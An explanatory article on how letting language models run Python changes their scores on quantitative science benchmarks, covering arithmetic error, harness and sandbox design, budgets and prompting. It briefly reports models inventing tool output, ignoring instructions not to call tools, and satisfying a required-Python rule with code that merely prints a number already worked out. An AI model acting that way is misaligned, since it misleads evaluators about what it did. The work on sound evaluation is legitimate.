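# Letting language models run Python on quantitative science questions, and what this does to their measured ability

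## What is measured when a model may run Python

A large language model is a neural network that continues a piece of text. People increasingly give these models quantitative science questions. Each question describes a physical situation in a few sentences, with some numbers, and has a numerical answer. To compare models, researchers count how many questions each model answers correctly on a benchmark, which is a fixed set of questions with known answers.

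A model can answer a quantitative science question by working everything out in writing, or by writing a short Python program, having a computer run it, and continuing from the output. The same model can score quite differently with the two methods, and the ranking of two models can even reverse. A percentage score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing whether the model could run code and whether it did.

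### Why computing in text goes wrong

A language model works in tokens, which are words, fragments of words or short strings of digits. At each step the network assigns a probability to every token that could come next, software picks one, and the network runs again on the text with that token added. It cannot change earlier tokens. This order suits prose better than arithmetic. A person doing long addition starts at the right and carries leftwards, but a model that answers at once has to write the leftmost digit first, and that digit can depend on carries from every column to its right.

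Writing out the working helps a model reach the right answer. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) popularised the term "chain of thought" for the intermediate reasoning that a model writes before its final answer. In one of the paper's examples, a cafeteria has 23 apples, uses 20 and buys 6 more. The model writes 27 when it answers at once, but gets 9 when it writes out the steps (23 − 20 = 3, then 3 + 6 = 9). The content of the steps matters, because when the researchers had models write a row of dots as long as the equation instead, accuracy stayed about the same as with no working. Developers now train "reasoning models" to write long chains of thought by default.

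Arithmetic in text is still unreliable, and how unreliable depends on how much working the model may write. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) reports that, without written reasoning, most models get over 90% of three-digit multiplications right, but even the most capable models of the time cannot do five-digit ones. Long reasoning helps, but *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025) reports that it uses 5,000 to 30,000 tokens for a single calculation.

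Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026), in *AI-rithmetic*, asked several models to add two numbers of up to 100 digits and write only the answer. The models included GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, which newer models have since replaced. Accuracy fell well below 100% as the numbers grew, and most models already had a noticeable error rate at 20 digits. One common error was to carry a 1 from a column that adds up to 9, or to forget the carry from one that adds up to 10. These errors are roughly independent, so if a model has probability p of making one at each of n places where it could occur, it gets the whole sum right with probability of about (1 − p)ⁿ.

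Small error rates compound over many steps. *Program of Thoughts Prompting* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a model that gets each addition right 90% of the time and so has less than a 1% chance of a correct result after 50 additions in a row. A more accurate model has the same problem with longer calculations. At 99.9% accuracy per step, it completes 50 steps correctly about 95% of the time, but 1,000 steps only about 37% of the time.

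Scientific calculations often take a thousand steps. Integrating a function numerically, for example, means dividing the area under its curve into many thin strips and adding them up, with a separate evaluation of the function for each strip. *INTEGRALBENCH* (Tang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 317 graduate-level integrals, asking for both a formula and a number. GPT-4.1, a model from 2025, found a correct formula at least once in three tries for 47.0% of the integrals, and a correct number for only 26.8%. The researchers checked the formulas by having another model write Python to evaluate them, which is roughly the help GPT-4.1 lacked when calculating its numbers.

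Root finding means looking for the value that makes an equation hold. *Can Large Language Models Solve Engineering Equations?* (Kodathala and Vunnam, 2026) includes the problem of finding a satellite's position on an elliptical orbit. The position follows from Kepler's equation, M = E − e sin E, where M is an angle that grows evenly with time, e measures how stretched the orbit is, and E is the angle to be found. Algebra can't isolate E, so one guesses and improves the guess. Newton's method uses the slope of the function to choose each new guess. With M and e both 0.6, it goes from 0.6 to 1.271, then 1.152, and settles at 1.147. A cruder method puts each guess into the right side of E = 0.6 + 0.6 sin E to get the next. Its first round gives 0.939, which is about 18% too low, so it needs several more.

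Models that work in prose often skip the repeated steps of an iterative calculation. *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* (Ran, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports this on a problem about the diameter of airborne particles. Text answers often stopped after one substitution or only noted that iteration was necessary, while code could repeat the calculation until the value settled.

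Kodathala and Vunnam measured the effect on 100 equations, most of which have no simple closed solution. When six models gave the number directly, their average errors ranged from roughly 77% to 126%. When the same models supplied only the equation and a starting guess, and a Newton solver computed the answer, their average errors ranged from 23% to 30%. The comparison favors the solver, because the first prompt told the models to provide the number directly. They would probably have done better with room to write out their working.

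*Close enough?* (Bolton, Tilaye and Day, 2026) found that when the small model Qwen3.5-2B got a multiplication wrong, its answer was off by only 1.1% on average. A science benchmark that accepts any answer within 5% would mark most of those answers correct. But an early error can grow beyond that tolerance if the result later goes into an exponential.

### Which steps Python can take over

The solver in Kodathala and Vunnam's test worked to a tolerance of 0.0001, so its arithmetic is very unlikely to have caused an average error above 20%. Wrong equations and poor starting guesses are more likely causes. Computing is only one step in answering a science question, and the model still does most of the others.

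| Step | In the satellite question | Can Python take it over? |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the physical model | Two bodies, no air drag | No |
| Setting up the equations | Kepler's equation, with 0.6 in the right places | No, though it can rearrange an equation once the model has written it |
| Computing | Finding E = 1.147 | Yes |
| Converting units | 1.147 radians is 65.7 degrees | The multiplication, but not the choice of conversion |
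| Stating the answer | Giving the quantity asked for, to the right precision | Only where the program's output counts as the answer |

Unit errors can go unnoticed. Python's sine function expects radians, but if the program passes it degrees, it still returns a number without any warning. Chen and colleagues describe a milder case, a question about when two trains meet. The program correctly returned 2.05 hours, but the answer options were clock times, so the result still had to be converted to two hours and three minutes and added to 11 a.m.

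Strong models still lose marks in the first row. One problem from Ran and colleagues concerns smoke spreading on a "totally overcast night", and the right coefficients depend on how stable the air is. DeepSeek-V4-pro assumed the air was stable because it was night. But cloud cover keeps the ground from cooling, which makes the air neutral, so the model used the wrong stability class, and running the code could not correct that. Across their 436 textbook problems in atmospheric science, models that can program competently had code scores within about 3 points of their text scores, so arithmetic no longer limited these models on questions like these.

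Errors can occur even in the case described in the last row. Bie and colleagues also found that Gemini 2.5 Pro did far better at long addition with code execution than without it. It still made errors, either because it never called the tool or because it miscopied the digits Python returned.

### From one program per question to calls in mid-reasoning

Handing the computing step to Python took its present form in November 2022, when two groups published nearly the same method. Chen and colleagues called theirs Program of Thoughts, and Gao, Madaan and colleagues (2022) called theirs Program-Aided Language Models (*PAL*). In both, the model sees a few worked examples and then writes a program for the new question. Python's interpreter executes the program, and in the basic version its output is the answer.

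Gao and colleagues tested how much running a program helps by replacing one number in each question of GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school word problems, with a random integer of up to seven digits. This made the arithmetic harder but left the required reasoning unchanged. On the original questions, OpenAI's model Codex scored 65.6% with a chain of thought and 72.0% with a program. On the altered ones, it scored 23.1% and 61.2%. The researchers compared the written reasoning for 25 questions before and after the change and found it nearly identical in 16 cases, which suggests that arithmetic was the main cause of the drop in the chain-of-thought score.

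Better arithmetic may not explain the whole gain from Python, though. Chen and colleagues used a calculator to correct the sums in Codex's chains of thought, which raised its GSM8K score from 63.1% to 65.4%. Having Codex write a program instead raised the score to 71.6%. They attribute the calculator's smaller gain to rigid matching, which missed many of the sums that needed correcting. How the model accessed a tool therefore affected its score, even when the calculations were easy.

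A model that writes a program in one go also cannot revise its approach after seeing the output. In *ReAct*, Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022) had a model alternate between a thought, an action and an observation of the result. Their tool for answering questions was a Wikipedia lookup, but the pattern carried over to Python. The survey *Agentic Tool Use in Large Language Models* (2026) treats ReAct as a representative starting point for this line of work. In *Toolformer*, Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues (2023) trained a model to insert tool calls into its own text, for instance to a calculator with the four basic operations. Generation pauses at the call, the software inserts the result, and generation continues.

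*What Are Tools Anyway?* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) defines a tool as a function interface to a program that runs outside the model, which the model uses by writing the call and its inputs. A tool call is the part of the model's output that makes this request, here to run Python and return the result. The harness is the program around the model that sends prompts, runs the code, returns the output and records the answer. The code runs in a sandbox, which is an isolated computing environment. Isolation matters for measurement as well as security. Wang and colleagues distinguish tools that compute from tools that fetch information, and Python with an internet connection can do both, so a model could look up an answer online without showing that it can calculate it.

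Today's models learn to call tools in training. *Exploring Extrinsic and Intrinsic Properties for Effective Reasoning with Code Interpreter* (Payoungkhamdee, Laosaengpha and colleagues, 2026) describes a common recipe. The model first imitates worked solutions that contain code and its output, then practises with a live interpreter, where the reward depends only on whether the final answer is right. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that the calls can come in the middle of the chain of thought. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) describes a model that alternates between reasoning and calls and keeps its earlier reasoning in context. Switching Python off for a model trained this way may remove a way of working that the training rewarded, as well as a convenient tool.

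### Three quantities behind one percentage

An evaluator who gives a model science questions may be after any of three quantities.

A model's unaided ability is its accuracy with text alone. This depends on how much reasoning is allowed, so a model that may write 30,000 tokens before answering is tested under different conditions from one that must answer at once. Its ability with a tool is its accuracy when given a stated tool, such as Python with certain libraries and a time limit. The tool gain is the accuracy with the tool minus the accuracy without it, for the same model on the same questions. It can be negative, because a model can get a question wrong with Python that it would have got right without it.

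The remaining quantity is the most the model can do, which nobody can observe directly. Evaluators try to get close to it through elicitation, which means choosing prompts, tools, budget and training to bring out what the model is capable of. Apart from chance variation, any actual score is a lower bound on this maximum. Someone checking whether a model could do something dangerous usually cares about the maximum, while someone choosing a model for a product without code execution cares about the unaided score.

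Access to Python can change which of two models scores higher. Suppose two hypothetical models take a benchmark of 100 questions. Model A sets up 70 correctly and calculates carefully, so it gets 63 right without Python. Model B sets up 82 correctly but makes more calculation errors and gets only 57 right. Assume for simplicity that Python fixes every calculation error and introduces none, and that a wrong set-up never leads to a right answer. With Python, Model A would then get 70 right and Model B would get 82.

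| Condition | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | 63 | 57 |
| Python available; A runs it on every question, B on 40% of them | 70 | 67 |
| Both run Python on every question | 70 | 82 |

A leads by 6 in text and trails by 12 when both models use Python throughout. Both rankings are valid, but the first reflects setting up the problem and calculating the answer, while the last reflects almost entirely the setup. In the middle row, B's 67 assumes that B calls Python regardless of whether a question requires it, so Python corrects 40% of the 25 answers B would otherwise have miscalculated. An evaluator could publish that row in good faith as "with Python" and conclude that A is the better model, when a clearer instruction to B would have reversed the result. The last two rows differ in B's call frequency, the share of questions on which a model makes at least one tool call.

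Schick and colleagues found a similar reversal when they compared their model Toolformer, which has 6.7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network), with GPT-3, which has 175 billion. On SVAMP, a set of arithmetic word problems, Toolformer scored 6.3% with tool calls disabled and 29.4% with them allowed, while GPT-3 scored 10.0%. On MAWPS, another such set, Toolformer went from 15.0% to 44.0%, while GPT-3 scored 19.8%. On a third set, ASDiv, Toolformer was slightly ahead even without tool calls. GPT-3 had no calculator in this comparison, so the results don't show which model would have scored higher if both had one.

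The same experiments illustrate elicitation. On WebQS, a set of general-knowledge questions for which the useful tool was mostly a search engine, Toolformer at its ordinary setting called a tool on 8.5% of questions and scored 19.3%. Schick and colleagues then changed one rule, so that the model started a call whenever the token that opens one was among the ten most likely next tokens. It then called a tool on every question and scored 26.3%, with the same network, tools and questions.

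## Building the loop that runs the model's code

To get more tool calls out of Toolformer, Schick and colleagues changed a rule in the software around the network. Anyone who tests a model with Python has to write or choose such software, called a harness, and even routine-looking decisions about it can change a score substantially. *In harmony with gpt-oss* (Mavrin, 2026) gives the example of Devstral Small 2, a coding model that scores 68% on a benchmark of software repairs in its developer's own harness and 56.4% in a public one.

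### The loop step by step

The harness starts a conversation with instructions, a description of the Python tool, and the question. It then repeats a short cycle until the model answers or a budget runs out.

```
conversation = [instructions + tool description, question]
calls = 0

repeat:
    if tokens_used >= TOKEN_BUDGET:
        return "no answer: out of tokens"

    reply = model.generate(conversation)
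    add reply to conversation

    if reply contains a tool call:
        if calls == CALL_BUDGET:
            return "no answer: out of calls"
        calls = calls + 1
        result = sandbox.run(code from the call, TIME_LIMIT)
        add shorten(output or error message) to conversation

    else if reply contains a line "Final answer: ...":
        return the value on that line

    else:
        return "no answer: no call and no final line"
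```

The model stops writing after it completes a call. The harness extracts the code, runs it in the sandbox and adds the output as a new message. The model then continues from the longer text.

Gong, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Guided by Trajectories*, write the same cycle as two equations:

(rₖ, tₖ) = π(q ⊕ τₖ₋₁)  and  eₖ = φ(tₖ)

Here q is the question, τₖ₋₁ is everything from the first k − 1 rounds, and ⊕ means joining the two texts. In round k, the model π produces reasoning rₖ and a tool call tₖ, and the environment φ runs the call and returns the result eₖ. The loop ends when the model gives a final answer or fills its context, the text it can take in at once. Because every result stays in the context, long outputs leave less room for reasoning.

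The loop returns error messages to the model just as it returns results, because an error message often contains what the model needs to fix its code. OpenAI's *Code Interpreter*, the documentation for the company's hosted Python tool, notes that a model can keep rewriting and rerunning failed code until it works.

A harness should handle its own faults differently from errors the model can respond to. *Sandboxing*, from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), describes how its open-source evaluation framework, Inspect, does this. Inspect shows the model expected errors, such as a timeout or a missing permission, so that it can try to recover. If the harness loses its connection to the sandbox, Inspect doesn't show the model the error and ends the question with an error status.

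### One question from prompt to answer

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *SCIBENCH*, collected 869 problems from college textbooks in physics, chemistry and mathematics. One problem concerns a black body, which is an ideal emitter of heat radiation. It asks how much energy the body gives off in blue light, at 450 nm, relative to red light, at 700 nm, when its temperature is 298 K. Planck's law gives

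ρ(λ₁)/ρ(λ₂) = (λ₂/λ₁)⁵ × (e^(hc/λ₂kT) − 1) / (e^(hc/λ₁kT) − 1)

where λ₁ is the blue wavelength, λ₂ the red one, h Planck's constant, c the speed of light, k Boltzmann's constant and T the temperature. The exponents are about 107.29 for blue and 68.97 for red. Subtracting 1 from numbers that large makes no practical difference, so the ratio is 9.108 × e^(68.97 − 107.29), or about 2.1 × 10⁻¹⁶.

Suppose a model works this out in text and rounds the exponents to three significant figures, as a student might. It then gets 107 and 69.0, which differ by 38.0 instead of 38.32. The result is 9.108 × e^(−38.0), or about 2.9 × 10⁻¹⁶, which is roughly 37% too high. The written solution looks correct, and rounding changed neither exponent by more than 0.3%, but the exponential turns an error of 0.32 in the difference into a factor of e^0.32, or 1.37.

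With Python, the prompt contains the problem, a note that the model can run Python with SciPy available, and a request to end with a line that starts "Final answer:" and gives the full number in scientific notation. The model writes down Planck's law and sends this program:

```python
from math import expm1              # expm1(x) is e**x - 1
from scipy.constants import h, c, k

T = 298
blue, red = 450e-9, 700e-9
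x_blue = h*c / (blue*k*T)
x_red = h*c / (red*k*T)

print(f"{x_blue:.2f} {x_red:.2f}")
print(f"{(red/blue)**5 * expm1(x_red) / expm1(x_blue):.3e}")
```

The sandbox returns two lines:

```
107.29 68.97
2.080e-16
```

The harness adds them to the conversation. The model can now check that the ratio is far below 1, as it should be for a body at room temperature, and it finishes with:

```
Final answer: 2.08e-16
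```

The textbook's answer is 2.10 × 10⁻¹⁶, about 1% higher. A change of 0.01 in the difference between the exponents is enough to explain that, so the marking rule has to allow some tolerance. SciBench also stores a number in scientific notation as two parts, here 2.10 and a "unit" of 10⁻¹⁶, so a harness that compares 2.08e-16 directly with 2.10 would mark a correct answer wrong.

Wang and colleagues report two attempts by GPT-4 at this problem. When it reasoned in text, it wrote the correct formula but made an arithmetic error and answered 4.39 × 10⁻¹⁶, about twice the right value. When it wrote a Python program, it put λ₁ in the numerator instead of the denominator and got 3.95 × 10³³, which would mean that an object at room temperature gives off vastly more blue light than red. A harness that takes the program's output as the answer has to record this value anyway. If the harness returns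 the output to the model instead, the model has a chance to notice the error.

### How the model hands over its code

**One program or repeated calls.** Program of Thoughts and PAL asked for one program per question. This uses few tokens, and anyone can rerun the program later to check the number. But the model loses the whole question if it misspells a variable, so the score partly measures whether it writes working code on the first attempt. Repeated calls let the model fix a crash, inspect an intermediate value or try another method, but they use more tokens and make each run harder to follow. A compromise is to allow another program only after a crash, so the model can fix coding slips but can't rethink its physics after seeing a number.

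The number of calls a model needs depends on its training. NVIDIA's tutorial *Inference with gpt-oss-120b using stateful Python code execution* (2025) allows 100 calls per attempt because the OpenAI model it uses "generates a lot of code". Gong and colleagues allowed three calls when they generated examples to train their own model, to keep the examples short. That limit could cut off a model that habitually runs many small programs.

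**Plain-text or native calls.** With a plain-text convention, the prompt might instruct the model to put its code between two tags, and the harness runs whatever it finds between them. This works with almost any model, even one not trained to call tools, and every model gets an identical prompt. But the parsing is fragile, because a model may forget a tag or write an example program that isn't meant to be run. If the harness doesn't stop generation at the closing tag, the model may also invent the output and reason from it.

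Native tool calling uses the structured format that the model learned in training. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes a format called harmony, which has separate channels for the chain of thought, function calls and the final answer. Messages can also name a recipient, which distinguishes code to be run from code written as an illustration. In OpenAI's sample code for *gpt-oss*, the harness checks whether the last message is addressed to "python". If so, it runs the code, adds the result to the conversation and calls the model again.

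The native format can matter a great deal for models like these. OpenAI warns that they won't work correctly without harmony, but many serving programs convert it to the more common Chat Completions format and back. Mavrin built a harness that keeps harmony throughout and supplies the tools the model seemed trained to use. In it, gpt-oss-20b scored 91.7% on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, where OpenAI had published 90.4% with tools. It scored 60.4% on the software benchmark SWE-bench Verified, where OpenAI had published 60.7%. The larger gpt-oss-120b has only 26% on that benchmark's public leaderboard, although OpenAI published 62.4%.

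Mavrin attributes the leaderboard gap to the harness. That is probably mostly right, but the experiment changed the tools and the message format together, so it can't show how much each contributed. Mavrin also reran only the smaller model.

The leaderboard logs do show that the model called a tool named apply_patch 860 times, although the harness didn't offer it. OpenAI built apply_patch for editing files, and the model apparently learned to use it in training. The failures stopped when Mavrin supplied the tool. The model called its tools reliably when their definitions were in the system message, which comes first and ranks highest, but not when they were in the developer message below it.

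Native calls are the better default for a model trained to call tools. Plain text is useful for older models, and as a second condition for checking how much the format matters. The choice can also affect how sensitive a score is to the prompt's wording.

The interface can also affect how many steps and tokens a model uses. In *The Devil Is in the Interface*, Xu, Saghir and colleagues (2026) had three models fix software bugs through several interfaces that offered nearly the same capabilities. Models that wrote blocks of Python fixed about as many bugs as models that typed shell commands, with 41.6% fewer steps and 56.3% fewer tokens. These weren't science questions, but a saving of that size could decide whether a model finishes within a tight budget.

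**The developer's sandbox or the evaluator's own.** Several AI companies offer to run the model's code on their own servers. UK AISI's *Standard Tools* describes an Inspect tool, `code_execution()`, that uses these services where they exist and otherwise uses Inspect's `python()` tool, which runs in a sandbox the evaluator sets up. The company's tool is likely to be closer to what the model used in training, but with the default setting, two models in the same comparison may get different libraries and limits. To compare models, it is safer to switch off the hosted services and use `python()` for all of them. To find out how well one model can do, an evaluator should also try its developer's tool.

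### What the code runs in

The loop can run all calls in one persistent Python session or start a fresh process for each call. In a persistent session, variables carry over between calls, as in a Jupyter notebook, so the model can load data once and then experiment with it. In a fresh process, each program has to define everything it uses. This takes more tokens, but anyone can rerun each program on its own, and the code can't silently use an old value from an earlier call.

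The tool should work as it did in the model's training, or at least its description should be accurate. OpenAI trained gpt-oss with Python in a "stateful Jupyter notebook environment", which keeps variables between calls, and NVIDIA's harness does the same. The version of the tool in OpenAI's public code doesn't keep them, so it comes with a replacement for the standard description. If an evaluator combines that version with the standard description, the model will rely on variables that no longer exist.

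Persistent sessions can also end unexpectedly. OpenAI's hosted containers expire after 20 minutes without use, and all the Python variables are lost. This is unlikely during one question, but it can happen if the harness waits that long in a queue between calls.

A sandbox for science questions should include at least NumPy for arrays, SciPy for integration and root finding, and SymPy for symbolic algebra, but an evaluator can't assume they are installed. By default, Inspect builds its sandbox from the official Python 3.12 image, which includes the standard library but none of these packages. The sandbox also has no network access by default, so the model can't install them. A capable model will then write its own integration routine in plain Python. It may well succeed, but the test now partly measures programming skill.

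SciPy also includes a table of physical constants, which the black-body program used. With this table, the model doesn't have to remember Planck's constant, so the tool provides a little information as well as computing. An evaluator who wants to test calculation alone can put the constants in the prompt for both conditions, which also keeps the text-only run from losing marks over a forgotten digit.

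Software versions are also worth recording. UK AISI points out that an image name such as `python:3.12-bookworm` can refer to different software after an update. Specifying the image by its digest, a fingerprint of its exact contents, prevents this.

**Time limits.** Some programs never finish, so each call needs a time limit. Inspect's `python()` tool has none unless the evaluator sets one, according to UK AISI's *inspect_ai.tool* reference. UK AISI's example uses 180 seconds. NVIDIA kept a limit of 10 seconds, even though the official prompt for gpt-oss specifies 120, and found no effect on accuracy. The questions were from mathematics competitions, where most programs are short. A simulation or a two-dimensional integral could easily need more than 10 seconds, so it would be unwise to copy that setting for physics without checking how many calls time out.

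A short time limit keeps the evaluation affordable and discourages brute-force searches, which is useful if the evaluator doesn't want to reward them. But the same number of seconds allows different amounts of computation on different machines, so evaluators should record the number of processors along with the limit.

Memory limits also differ. OpenAI's containers have 1 GB by default and up to 64 GB on request, while an example in Inspect's documentation allows 0.5 GB. A NumPy array of 100 million 64-bit floating-point numbers takes 0.8 GB, so a program that creates one could run in OpenAI's default container but crash in the Inspect example.

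**Long outputs.** A model sometimes prints every step of a simulation. Inspect's built-in sandboxes silently keep only the last 10 MB of a program's output. This limit protects the computer that runs the evaluation. The model's context needs a second, much smaller limit, perhaps a few thousand characters.

Keeping the end of the output is usually sensible, because the last line of a Python error report names the error and the last thing a program prints is often its result. Keeping the beginning preserves column headings and the first values. The best option is to keep some of both, with a note between them giving the number of characters left out. Without the note, the model may mistake a partial table for a complete one.

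**Network access.** A test of calculation should run with the network off, so that the model can't look up the answer. Inspect blocks the network by default, but a custom Compose file, which configures the container, completely replaces Inspect's default file, including the line that blocks the network. An evaluator who supplies one only to raise the memory limit would therefore give the model internet access by accident. The block also applies only inside the container, so a separate web search tool would still work.

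Internet access can be partial. OpenAI's hosted shell tool accepts a list of permitted domains, so a model can install packages but not browse. Installing the packages beforehand is simpler and gives every run the same versions. Isolation also protects the evaluator from unreviewed code written by the model. OpenAI warns that the container in its sample code is permissive and should be restricted further before real use.

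### Budgets, and what happens when one runs out

A model that can run code can get stuck in a loop of failing programs. UK AISI's *Setting Limits* lists limits on time, messages, turns, tokens and cost. A turn limit counts only the model's replies, while a message limit also counts the prompt and every result from the sandbox. With two messages at the start and one call per turn, a limit of 30 messages leaves room for 13 calls and an answer. A limit on clock time includes waiting for a busy server, so a model can lose marks because its provider was slow. Inspect has a separate limit on working time that excludes most of this waiting.

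Token limits need the most care, because the harness sends the whole conversation to the model again after each call. Suppose the prompt has 1,000 tokens and each of 10 rounds adds another 1,000. The rounds add only 10,000 tokens, but the model receives 1,000 + 2,000 + … + 10,000 = 55,000 tokens of input. By default, Inspect's token limit counts both input and output, so the same limit is much tighter for a model that makes many calls than for one that answers in a single long reply. A limit on output tokens alone is fairer for comparing runs with and without Python.

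NVIDIA's tutorial compares runs with and without Python under unequal token budgets. The text-only run could use the full 131,072-token context of the gpt-oss models, while the Python run could generate at most 120,000 tokens, to leave room for the code's output. Each run made 16 attempts at each of the 30 questions in AIME 2025. With Python, the model was right in 96.67% of attempts and gave no answer in 0.83% (4 of 480). Without Python, it was right in 94.17% and always answered. If all 4 missing answers had been correct, the gain from Python would have risen only from 2.5 points to about 3.3. The Python run also used fewer tokens on average (14,463 against 21,070), so the lower cap probably mattered in only a few attempts.

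The amount of reasoning allowed can matter more. OpenAI tested gpt-oss-20b on AIME 2025 at three levels of reasoning effort. With tools, its score rose from 37.1% to 57.5% at low effort, from 72.1% to 90.4% at medium, and from 91.7% to 98.7% at high. The gain from tools shrank from about 20 points at low effort to 7 at high effort. Part of this drop is a ceiling effect, since a model at 91.7% can't gain 20 points, but it also fits the idea that long written reasoning and Python partly replace each other. The effort level an evaluator chooses can therefore change how valuable Python looks.

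When a question's budget runs out, Inspect ends the question and grades whatever text is there, which nearly always counts as wrong. This is a reasonable measure of what the model achieves within the budget. Another option is to give the model one last turn without tools and ask for its best answer. That recovers cases in which the model already had the right number and was still checking it, and it probably comes closer to measuring what the model can do. Leaving unfinished questions out of the score is the worst option, because hard questions are more likely to use up the budget, so dropping them inflates the score.

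Retries raise a similar problem. In the high-effort software test, whenever a run overflowed the context, Mavrin restarted it until the model reached a final message. The 60.4% score is therefore more generous than the usual single-attempt score, because the model got new chances after these failures. Retrying after a server fault is fine, but doing so after the model has exhausted its own budget changes what the score measures.

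### Recognising failures in the log

A wrong answer in the final table can come from the model, the harness or the sandbox. The log usually shows which, if it records the code and full output of every call and the reason the run ended.

| What the log shows | Likely cause | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| `ModuleNotFoundError: No module named 'scipy'` | The sandbox lacks a library | Rebuild the sandbox and rerun |
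| `NameError` for a variable from an earlier call | The model expected a persistent session | Keep the session, or correct the tool description and rerun |
| Empty output and no error | The program calculated a value but never printed it | Return a note that there was no output |
| The program hit the time limit | Slow code or an endless loop | Report the timeout to the model and let it continue |
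| The sandbox didn't respond | A fault in the infrastructure | Rerun, and don't count it as wrong |
| The process ended without a Python error report | Often a lack of memory | Check the memory limit |
| The output starts in the middle of a line | The harness cut off the beginning | Add a note where text is missing |
| A call to a tool that doesn't exist | The model used a tool name from its training | Offer the tool under that name, or return an error that lists the real ones |
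| Raw tool-call syntax in the final answer | The harness didn't recognise the call | Fix the parser and rerun |
| The last message is a result from the sandbox | A budget ran out | Report how often this happened |

Empty output often occurs because the model writes code as if for a notebook. A notebook displays the value of the last line automatically, but an ordinary Python script needs `print` to show it. If the model ends its program with a bare variable name, it may get nothing back.

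A timeout can mean that the program ran too long or that the sandbox failed to respond, and the two can look alike because in both cases the program returns no result. Newer versions of Inspect record which happened, and UK AISI suggests using this to keep sandbox failures out of the scores.

Unrecognised calls are easy to miss because the run appears to end normally. *Harmony Response Format sometimes outputted when using gpt-oss-120b as an Agent*, a post on the LangChain developer forum, describes an agent that worked properly on questions needing a couple of tool calls. On questions needing about five or more, it would at some point output a raw call, which the software treated as the final answer. An evaluator who looked only at scores would conclude that the model was bad at longer problems.

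Mavrin's harness names each of these failures and sorts them by whether the model can recover. It retries up to ten times after a malformed call, an unknown tool or a reply with neither a call nor an answer, but it ends the run when the context overflows or the model reaches its step limit. Counting each type of failure over a whole benchmark is a quick way to check whether the harness suits the models being compared. If one model has hundreds of malformed calls and another has none, the harness probably doesn't suit the first model, and their scores aren't yet comparable.

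Some failures produce no error message. The program with the misplaced λ₁ ran without complaint, and only someone who knows the physics would object to its output. If a log contains no tool calls, the model may have decided that it didn't need Python, or a setup mistake may have kept the tool description from reaching it. An evaluator can check for a setup mistake before the real test by asking for something the model can't plausibly work out in text, such as the SHA-256 hash of a random string, a long code that Python computes instantly. If the model returns the correct hash and the log shows the tool call, the loop works.

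## Telling the model when to use Python

A model with a working Python tool may rarely call it. In *Tunable Tool-Call Rates in LLM Agents via Representation Steering*, Chen, Siu and colleagues (2026) gave five models a web search tool, a calculator and Python. Under a neutral instruction, the models could use the tools when helpful but were "not required to use them". The 600 questions included obscure facts, grade-school word problems, and puzzles about dates and sorting words. Qwen3-4B called a tool on 7% of the questions, while a larger model from the same family did so on 83%.

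When Qwen3-4B called a tool, it always chose the calculator, and gpt-oss-20b and Gemma 4 rarely chose Python even for the puzzles it suited best. An evaluator who wants to measure the effect of Python should therefore offer it as the only tool. The exact rates may not hold in ordinary use, because the researchers bypassed the written reasoning of models that reason by default.

### Four kinds of instruction

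An instruction can forbid, permit, encourage or require the use of Python. Any of these instructions could accompany, for example, a SciBench physics question reproduced in *Adapting While Learning* (Lyu, Cao and colleagues, 2025). A block with a charge of 8.00 × 10⁻⁵ C sits in an electric field with components of 3,000 and −600 N/C, and the model has to find the size of the force on it. The field strength is √(3000² + 600²), or about 3,059 N/C, and multiplying by the charge gives 0.245 N.

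| Kind | Model sentence | Question about the model that the score answers |
|---|---|---|
| Forbid | "Work out the force in writing. You can't run code in this test." | How often is it right unaided? |
| Permit | "You can run Python if you find it useful, but you don't have to." | How well does it do when it decides for itself? |
| Encourage | "Arithmetic in writing often goes wrong, so use Python for the numerical steps." | How well can it do with Python, if it may still skip the tool where code adds nothing? |
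| Require | "Run Python to compute the force before you give your final answer." | How well does it do when it has to use a program on every question? |

The score is hardest to interpret when the model is merely permitted to use Python, because it then depends both on how well the model solves problems and on how well it judges when to compute. It is still the right score for someone choosing a model for a product in which Python is available and users give no instructions about it. Encouraging the model to use Python usually gives a better estimate of what it can do with the tool. Strictly requiring Python means that, on conceptual questions, the model has to invent a program that serves no purpose.

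The safest way to forbid Python is to remove the tool. In *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) left the tools in place and told six open models "do not use any tools". On 450 tasks with three linked steps each, Llama-3.1-8B still made 639 calls, compared with 1,005 without the instruction, while Qwen3-4B made only 13. If the harness runs such calls, the "text-only" scores include some help from the tool, and some models get more help than others.

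A model that learned to write code in training may write a program even when it has no tool to run it, and then make up the output. When the Python tool is removed, the prompt should therefore also say that no code can run.

A model can fail to follow a requirement to use Python, just as it can fail to follow a ban, so the harness has to check for compliance. When a model answered directly under the "force" condition of Lyu and colleagues, the harness prompted it to use a tool before answering. Even so, a model can satisfy the rule with a program that only prints a number it has already worked out in text, so call frequency can be 100% even if Python has computed nothing.

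Describing the tool pushes some models towards calling it, so a prompt that leaves out instructions about when to call it is not neutral. In tests by Sun and colleagues, models without such instructions made between about 2,100 and 4,400 calls on 2,250 tasks. Llama-3.3-70B made 1,482 calls on the 750 easiest tasks, which included sums such as 20 + 20.

### The 2023 experiment with GPT-4 Code Interpreter

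Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2023) ran an early test of such instructions in *Solving Challenging Math Word Problems Using GPT-4 Code Interpreter*. They tested OpenAI's GPT-4 Code Interpreter, which could write Python, run it and continue from the output, on the MATH benchmark of competition problems under four prompts. They also counted how many times it ran code per problem, which is a different measure from call frequency.

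The first prompt prohibited code, and the model ran almost none. The second allowed a single block of code, similar to PAL's one-program method. The model ran code about once per problem, and accuracy rose by 6.9 points. The third prompt did not restrict code use. The model typically ran code several times per problem and scored 69.69%, clearly higher than with a single block.

The fourth prompt told the model to solve the problem step by step with the code interpreter and added "please verify your answer using code interpreter". If the check failed, the model was supposed to revise its solution and check again. The model ran code even more often, and accuracy rose to 73.54%.

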